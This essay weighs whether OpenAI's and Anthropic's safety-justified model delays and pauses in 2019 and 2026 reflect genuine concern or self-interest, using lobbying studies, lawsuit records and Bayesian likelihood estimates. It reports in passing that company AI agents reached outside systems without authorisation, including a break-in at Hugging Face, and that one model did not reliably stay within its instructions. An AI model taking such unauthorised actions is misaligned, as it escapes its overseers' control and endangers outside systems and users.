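A private email from three years earlier, reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, helps show how OpenAI's leaders thought about openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

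The email makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the safety argument in 2019 to attract attention. It is weaker evidence about GPT-2 in particular, because Sutskever was worried about an AI that improved itself very rapidly, not about fake news. The email also contains a self-interested motive that OpenAI did not advertise, but it was a motive for openness rather than secrecy. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes Sutskever's view that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term "for recruitment purposes".

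OpenAI probably welcomed the publicity, but concern about misuse better explains the nine months of work. Drafts from January 2019 could change that judgement, for example if they showed that the communications staff had proposed withholding the model before anyone had assessed its risks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised the same suspicion about a much more capable model. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that security professionals could fix software before attackers had a similar tool. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model scored 83.1% in Anthropic's own run of CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can exploit real software flaws. The company's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.6%.

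AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* reports that some developers who build on AI models suspected Anthropic of presenting a business constraint, the expense of running a large model, as a safety decision. They pointed to what open-source models could already do. Publicity is a third possible motive, because the restricted model generated months of headlines before the public could use its successor.

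Anthropic released that successor, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. It blocks answers in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A product manager told Fortune that Anthropic was releasing the model because it now felt more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

This pattern suggests that a shortage of computing power isn't the whole explanation. Requests for poems use computing power too, so a shortage gives a company no reason to single out people who ask about hacking. Anthropic could also have raised its price until demand matched its capacity, without choosing customers by occupation.

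The evidence is only moderately strong, because a company that had cited hacking in April would have looked foolish releasing the model in June without safeguards, even if the shortage was its main reason. As an illustration, an investigator might put the probability of seeing such topic-specific limits at 0.9 if danger was the main reason and 0.5 if the shortage was. The likelihood ratio would be 1.8, so an investigator who began with even odds would now put the probability that danger was the main reason at 64%.

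The timing of Fable 5's release is more awkward for Anthropic. According to the AI company WaveSpeed, Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month. Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers, who had repaired only 97, or 6%, by May 22. WaveSpeed says this gap is why Anthropic had not yet released the model publicly. Fable 5 came out 18 days later, when most of the reported flaws were almost certainly still unrepaired.

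Anthropic may have decided that blocking questions about hacking made the missing repairs less important. WaveSpeed also reports that Anthropic had said safeguards needed to come first, a condition Anthropic later claimed to have met. But competition or the need for revenue could have shortened the wait. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need three dates: when the safeguards passed their tests, when new computing capacity became available, and when managers chose the release date. If Anthropic had spare capacity throughout May, a shortage can't explain why it waited that month. If managers chose June 9 before anyone had tested the safeguards, the stated reason for the release is doubtful.

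### Public positions and lobbying

Companies have more to gain from concealing their motives when they talk to lawmakers. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February of that year about how the industry influences American policy. None of the experts then worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

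The most common answer, given in 15 of the 17 interviews, was setting the agenda. A company can do this by hosting a workshop on the risks it would prefer officials to discuss, or by publishing a voluntary policy that legislators then use as a template. Experts in 13 interviews mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. In ten, they mentioned influence over academics, who often depend on companies for funding and computing power, and in nine, they mentioned control of information, such as OpenAI's silence about the details of GPT-4.

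Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, whereas critics often accuse large developers of wanting strict rules to keep small competitors out. Only three experts discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One of them thought regulation could hardly keep anyone out of a business in which a single training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staff member said that a large company may instead want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to catch up while it has nothing new to pay for.

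Wei and colleagues also state that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. They cite press reports rather than their own interviews. In June 2023, for example, Time reported that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because Altman was mainly asking for rules on future, more powerful models. An investigator should therefore compare what a company says about the same rule in public and in private.

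A company can also support one rule while trying to weaken another. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. The company later drafted a federal bill that critics say would override significant parts of state law. It may sincerely prefer a single national standard, so a useful test is to compare the duties its bill would add with those it would remove.

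Larger studies of lobbying have trouble establishing motives. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news coverage of major AI events for methods of influence. They identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared them with the methods of tobacco, drug and oil companies. An investigator can use this catalogue to decide where to look, but not to establish motives, because a company that sincerely wanted a good law would also publish articles and meet officials. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy against the public interest, and most of their experts did not think American AI policy had reached that point.

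### Documents from *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose to get rich. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would "take me to $1B", and he testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

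The entry shows that Brockman thought about becoming rich, but not that money determined what OpenAI did, since someone can want both a fortune and safe AI.

A longer entry, from November 2017, is closer to evidence of concealment. Brockman wrote that he did not want to say "we're committed" to the non-profit, because if the founders formed a company three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers quoted this as an admission. OpenAI published more of the journal in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that the entry shows the opposite. It said that Musk had demanded the commitment as one of his conditions, and that the founders refused to give it because it might turn out to be false.

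Both sides chose their quotations to win a lawsuit. Musk's filing quoted him as wanting an "essentially" philanthropic endeavour. Fuller notes of the call show that, in the same sentence, he asked how to move from a non-profit to some form of company. He added that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". An investigator who read only the filing would have thought Musk was much more attached to the non-profit than he was.

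The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims, so the verdict did not settle whose account was right. OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk of a concealed motive, saying that he wanted to help his own AI company, xAI. He had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's non-profit, but xAI, as a rival, could still have gained from the disruption.

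The trial also produced evidence from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who described Altman as someone who would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. If she is right, none of his statements, even a private one, is by itself a reliable guide to his motives. But the trial records are mostly about money and control of the company, and contain little about why OpenAI delayed any particular model.

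### Support for rules that bind the supporter

Developers can answer that they have asked for laws that would restrict their own products. After the release of Mythos, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that he wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards.

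Some binding rules are still convenient for a large company. Suppose a law requires audits that cost every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, but half the revenue of a company with $100 million. A large company's support for such a law is weak evidence of good intentions. Its support for a power to block dangerous releases is stronger evidence, because that power would most restrict whichever developer has the most capable model, which is often Anthropic.

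In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but that his later proposals "all benefit Anthropic". He argues that Amodei wants the government to impose testing and auditing practices that Anthropic has already adopted. This argument fits much of SB 53. It fits the proposal for embedded evaluators less well, because Anthropic committed to this access only when Amodei proposed it for everyone. It doesn't fit the power to block a release, because a company can't adopt that by itself.

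The stronger objection to Amodei's proposal is that Anthropic risked little by supporting it. Axios notes that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, so Congress was unlikely to enact them. The FRONTIER Act should provide a better test in the new Congress, because it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a dangerous model. Anthropic's public support will be much more convincing if its lobbyists defend that power when the bill is close to passing, and less convincing if they ask for exceptions that would cover its own models.

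Developers can also fairly object that publishing proof of their reasons may do harm. Publishing thousands of unrepaired software flaws would have shown how dangerous Mythos Preview was, but it would also have helped attackers. A company can instead show the evidence to an outside body in confidence and publish the details after the flaws are repaired. If it does neither, outsiders have good reason to keep doubting its stated reasons.

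### Suspicion that every act confirms

A suspicion about motives is useless if nothing could count against it. Someone might say that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity, and that its later release proved the model had never been dangerous. If OpenAI had kept the model secret, the same person could have said that it was protecting its technology. A critic can likewise dismiss a company's support for a bill as an attempt to burden its rivals, and its opposition as an attempt to avoid regulation. People who believe in a company's good intentions make the same mistake when they treat every delay as proof of conscience and every release as something the company reluctantly had to do.

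Critics can prevent this by writing down in advance what would disprove their suspicion. If a critic attributes a developer's limits on hacking to a shortage of computing power, and the limits remain after the developer gets more chips, the critic should give up that explanation, or at least trust it less. If the critic then proposes publicity as the motive, that explanation needs its own test.

Finding a selfish motive doesn't settle whether the act was good. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview kept the model away from criminals for two months, but it also kept the model from small organisations that could have used it to repair their own software. The restriction had both effects whether Anthropic acted out of pure concern or only because it lacked chips.

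## A worked case: the pauses and delays of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed work on new models, citing safety. OpenAI acted after its agents had reached outside systems without authorisation. Anthropic did the same in the summer. On November 30, Amodei announced a larger step, a delay to Anthropic's next training run, but he says no incident prompted it.

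Some other delays that summer don't count as restraint because the government compelled them. One was Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

### What stopped and what continued

| Date | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Estimated cost | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
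| Announced August 18 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until August 28 | Sales of existing models | Stronger safeguards after agents reached outside systems | About two weeks of training | OpenAI's own account |
| Announced August 31 | Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Other training | Agents had reached outside systems | Several weeks of some kinds of training | Anthropic's own account |
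| Disclosed by September 25 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | Safety and security work, after an agent reached the internet | "Real competitive cost", with no figure | OpenAI's own account |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Lost sales of a newer model, amount unknown | Press reports; no published outside test |
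| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: the start of training for its next model, from November to January | Sales of existing models; other research | Security of model weights; alignment | Perhaps up to $2.7 billion a quarter | Anthropic's own account |
| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve future models, for 14 days | Safety research; use of older models | Slowing AI that builds its successors | Perhaps one or two days of research per model | Anthropic's own account |
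| Announced November 30 | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | Better detection of misuse | Unknown | Anthropic's own account |

The August dates come from Axios and from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The best source for September is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and Brockman published on November 30. They wrote that the company had paused "our most capable models". Business Standard reported this as "most of its capable models", which would be a much larger sacrifice.

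Headlines also exaggerated Anthropic's delay. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, suggests that the company stopped a training run, but the article describes a delay to pretraining, the first stage of building a model.

Outsiders have little to check these accounts against. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. According to the same article, METR's researchers worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29. Their report was about how fast its models are improving, but they may have seen the training schedule, so an investigator should ask them.

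### When Anthropic decided

Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading and two weeks after California sued OpenAI. Anthropic had probably decided on the delay before either event, because it had already told investors in its October 26 prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month.

The prospectus and the essay probably describe the same delay, though Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed this. If they do, neither the lawsuit nor the jump in the share price on November 30 can have caused the delay, though both could have influenced how Amodei presented it. If there were two delays, the earlier one is evidence that Anthropic would hold back before its listing, but the later one could have been a response to the events of November.

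Anthropic gave investors a narrower reason than it gave the public. In the prospectus, it said it wanted to prevent the theft of model weights and intellectual property. In November, Amodei added the goal of improving the model's alignment. Theft could harm other people, because a criminal could use the model without its safeguards, but it would also give a rival a model that Anthropic had spent heavily to build. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have delayed too, at least for a while, so part of the delay may not have been restraint.

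### What the delays cost

Delaying a model matters to Anthropic because its customers quickly switch to new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. thezvi puts that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter.

If revenue would otherwise have kept growing at 45% a quarter, and the delay pushed all of this growth back by six weeks, revenue in each later quarter would be about 16% lower, a loss of $2.7 billion on sales of $16.8 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because growth also depends on prices, marketing and models that Anthropic had already trained. The cost could be close to zero if the company would not have been ready to start in November anyway.

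Losing time may matter more than losing sales. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equals roughly eight to 18 weeks of progress a year earlier.

The 14-day wait sets research back much less, since researchers can go on using the previous model. If a new model would make their work 10% faster, they lose about 1.4 days of work by waiting 14 days for it. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set them back six to nine days on the same assumption.

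OpenAI's costs are harder to estimate. Altman and Brockman gave no figure and did not say how long the September pause lasted. The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra depends on how many customers would have paid more for it than for GPT-6 Astra, and how many leave for a competitor because they can't get it.

### Why OpenAI held back

The incidents almost certainly triggered OpenAI's two training pauses, but an incident doesn't always lead to a pause. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed in September that its own agents had reached outside systems in May, and Google kept releasing models. An explanation therefore has to cover why OpenAI's managers responded by pausing.

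A comfortable lead can't explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, six days before the decision became public, and thezvi later judged that model clearly the best available. The race model predicts that a company that has just fallen behind will hurry, but OpenAI shelved its next release. (Managers may also have thought the new model too small an improvement to win back the lead.)

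The reputation explanation fits better. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its instructions, which put customers at risk as well as strangers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the model before selling it.

Fear of the law may also have contributed. California was already investigating OpenAI in September, and officials had delayed GPT-5.6 in the summer, so managers knew the government could interfere with a release. The state's lawsuit came too late to have caused any of the acts in the table, but it could affect how long the company stays cautious.

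KTVU attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. This fits the explanations based on staff pressure and professional norms, and 350 of the company's employees had signed the July statement on pacing. But such warnings also give a company that fears lawsuits a good reason to stop. The minutes of the release meeting would be the most useful record, particularly if they show whether managers first learned of the problem from the researchers and whether anyone threatened to leave.

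The prospect of a share sale is a poor explanation for OpenAI's conduct. Yeni Şafak reports that the company planned to delay its listing until 2027 and that Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised".

The November essay is weak evidence of the leaders' convictions because it came two months after the pause. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also complained that OpenAI was making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. If they meant this, OpenAI's restraint partly depends on what its competitors do, as the race model predicts.

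### Why Anthropic held back

In his September essay, Amodei promised only one step that did not depend on anyone else, admitting embedded evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) complained that this committed the company to being watched but not to slowing down. Just over six weeks later, the prospectus disclosed the delay.

Anthropic's position in the race had improved in the meantime. Opus 5.5 had put it back in the lead, and OpenAI had paused training and shelved a release. Anthropic could also afford to wait, since it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The race model predicts restraint under these conditions. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic's managers discussed OpenAI's pause when they chose the new date.

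Google's progress is the main evidence against this explanation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google claimed the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker is hostile to Amodei's proposals, and Google's release notes would be a better source for the dates. If the account is right, Anthropic kept to its delay even after a rival took the lead on one important measure. But one index doesn't show that Google led overall, and Anthropic had already told investors about the delay by then.

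Competition had more influence on Anthropic's releases. A week after the September essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the company was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Opus 5.5 came out three days later. Tech Trenches adds that updated versions of Fable and Mythos followed on November 9, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* confirms recent updates to both. The releases suggest that Anthropic was more willing to postpone a future model than one it could sell before its listing. They don't break a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting technical progress.

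The critic at Tech Trenches suspects that Anthropic's warnings are publicity, because they keep coming close to product launches and fundraising, but admits that this doesn't prove anyone planned the timing. In a busy year, the dates could also often match by chance. Suppose Anthropic has 12 launches or financing events a year, and an essay counts as a match if it appears within 11 days before or after one. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 276 days, so an essay published on a random date would match 76% of the time.

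The way Anthropic first disclosed the delay is evidence against publicity as the reason for it. A company hoping to impress investors would probably have announced the delay prominently before pricing its shares. Anthropic instead mentioned it among more than 90 pages of risks and warned that its safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. Publicity better explains the later essay than the decision to delay.

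Amodei is open about wanting to influence the law. He described Anthropic's voluntary steps as a "demonstration of our belief in these principles", and he wants Congress to enact those principles. The announcement could help persuade legislators or help the company shape their bill. He may still have expected the law to help Anthropic more than he admitted.

His claim that no incident prompted the delay also doesn't rule out the influence of an earlier one. In September, he said that AI companies should slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in may already have changed his mind, so that no new incident was needed. This fits the explanation from conviction, but it also fits the one from staff pressure, since hundreds of Anthropic's employees had signed the July statement.

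A shortage of suitable computers may also explain the delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. If the clusters could not have been ready before January, their construction schedule may have determined the new date. An investigator should find out when the clusters became available and how the computers intended for the November run were used in the meantime.

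### Putting numbers on the evidence

The tables below compare two explanations for each company's restraint, concern for others and self-protection. Concern for others means that leaders would have held back even if the company had nothing to gain. Self-protection means that they mainly wanted to avoid theft, lost customers or trouble with the law. A likelihood ratio above 1 favours concern for others. The ratios are my judgements, not measurements.

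| Evidence about Anthropic's delay | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The prospectus mentions theft; alignment appears only in the later essay | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic kept releasing new models before its listing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It is moving over 100 more employees to alignment, security and other safety work | 1.5 | 3 |
| It adopted the 14-day wait, which does nothing to prevent theft | 1 | 2 |
| All four multiplied | 0.3 | 4.3 |

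The first ratio is below 1 because a company protecting itself would emphasise theft. It is only a little below 1 because a company worried about harm to strangers would fear theft too, and because lawyers write prospectuses for investors. The staff transfers favour concern for others because self-protection doesn't require that much alignment work, though a company whose agents misbehave needs some. The 14-day wait may be no evidence at all, since it is a small sacrifice and could help win support for a law.

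Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a 23% probability that concern for others was the better explanation with the low ratios, and 81% with the high ones. The low and high ratios in each row differ by at most a factor of two, but their products differ by a factor of 14. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree only slightly about each piece of evidence and still reach opposite conclusions.

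The rows aren't fully independent either. Amodei announced the staff transfers and the 14-day wait in the same essay, so someone who has already counted the transfers may think the wait adds no further evidence. Removing the wait lowers the high result to 68%. The result also depends on the starting odds. A sceptic who starts at 4 to 1 for self-protection and uses all four rows ends with a probability between 7% and 52% for concern for others.

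| Evidence about OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI acted only after agents had reached outside systems | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| It resumed its largest run in late August, and another incident followed about three weeks later | 0.6 | 1 |
| It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns, just after a rival had taken the lead | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 0.29 | 2 |

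Starting from even odds, the probability of concern for others is between 22% and 67%. The first row reflects that customers and officials are already watching after an incident, so even a company that cares only about itself has reason to stop. Without that row, the range would be 42% to 71%. Anthropic's claim that no incident prompted its delay is therefore worth checking. If internal records showed that one had, the first row of the OpenAI table would apply to Anthropic as well.

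The second row is weaker because careful people can misjudge when it is safe to resume. The third row could be stronger if OpenAI expected GPT-6.1 Astra to sell well, or weaker if managers thought lawsuits over it would cost more than its sales would earn.

Neither calculation supports a confident verdict. Because the ranges overlap, the calculations also don't show that one company acted more from conscience than the other.

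### Do the pauses protect incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that Amodei's plan depends too much on the officials who would enforce it. According to Freedom Bunker, he believes rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let established developers write the law and keep others out.

This objection is strongest for testing and audits, because a company that raised $81 billion can pay for them much more easily than one still trying to reach the frontier. It is weaker for the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which would apply to models that advance the frontier and so would slow the leaders while allowing a company behind them to catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and neither position would obviously help an incumbent.

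Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei's essay supports. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company promoted in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if the danger was imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After critics objected that the draft would override state laws, an Anthropic policy lead said that the company would revise that part. Amodei's essay came six weeks after the draft became public, and he now wants regulators to be able to block both releases and internal training. The company may have changed its mind, so the text it supports when Congress negotiates a bill will be better evidence of its position than either document.

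### Do they matter enough?

Another objection is that the companies gave up too little to affect the danger. Tech Trenches contrasts the six-week delay with an earlier, four-month one. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches complains that the longer delay got only a defensive post, while the shorter one got an essay and a legislative programme. If publicity had determined how much Anthropic was willing to sacrifice, we might have expected the longer delay to get more of it.

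Amodei replies that six weeks is a lot, because the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. Losing that much time is a real risk for the company, but the world gains much less if other developers don't slow down. The voluntary 14-day wait has the same problem. It is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants for everyone, which suggests he sees a limit to what Anthropic can do alone.

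thezvi makes a more basic objection. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. A developer could go on taking six-week delays for years without ever reaching the point at which it would have to stop.

OpenAI's proposal is even less detailed. Altman and Brockman want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that their essay leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that crossed it. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses some improvements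 in reasoning.

The company replies that common standards are necessary because a developer that pauses alone can lose ground to less careful competitors. OpenAI did take one small step without waiting for others by publishing its own perplexity figures, which it considers commercially sensitive. But outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

### What would tell the explanations apart

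Anthropic says that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January 2027. A start on schedule would not by itself mean that the delay was for show, since the work may be finished. The company could make the test much more useful by giving its evaluators a written list of the conditions for starting, before it knows whether it will meet them. Starting with several conditions unmet would be evidence against concern for others as the explanation, while extending the delay because of an alignment problem that only its own staff knew about would strengthen that explanation considerably.

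Google or OpenAI may release a model in the next few weeks that clearly beats Anthropic's best, which would test whether Anthropic's delay depends on its lead. If Anthropic then drops a condition or begins training early, its restraint probably depended on being ahead. If it keeps waiting, a comfortable lead can't explain the delay. The same test applies to its hold on general releases, which is supposed to last until the company gets better at detecting misuse.

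Embedded evaluators could check the parts that outsiders can't see. For the 14-day wait, they would need a log of every task that used the new model, including the safety research the rule exempts, because a researcher could label a project as safety research even if its main result was a better way to train models. For the training delay, they should report the original start date, the reason for each change and the date when the secure clusters were ready. thezvi doubts that the evaluators have the full access Anthropic and OpenAI promised, so their reports should also list the records they asked for and did not receive.

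The next test at OpenAI is how the company handles GPT-6.1 Astra or its successor. If it releases the model soon after a competitor's launch, without new evidence that the model stays within its instructions, commercial pressure will look like the stronger influence. A pause prompted by OpenAI's own test results, before any agent has reached an outside system, would also be a useful sign.

One strong piece of evidence could do more to settle the question than all the evidence now public. For example, evaluators might report that Anthropic extended its delay over an alignment problem while a rival was clearly ahead, and that managers expected neither the problem nor the extension to become public. If such a report would be ten times as likely under concern for others as under self-protection, the low estimate for Anthropic would rise from 23% to 75%, and the high estimate from 81% to 98%.
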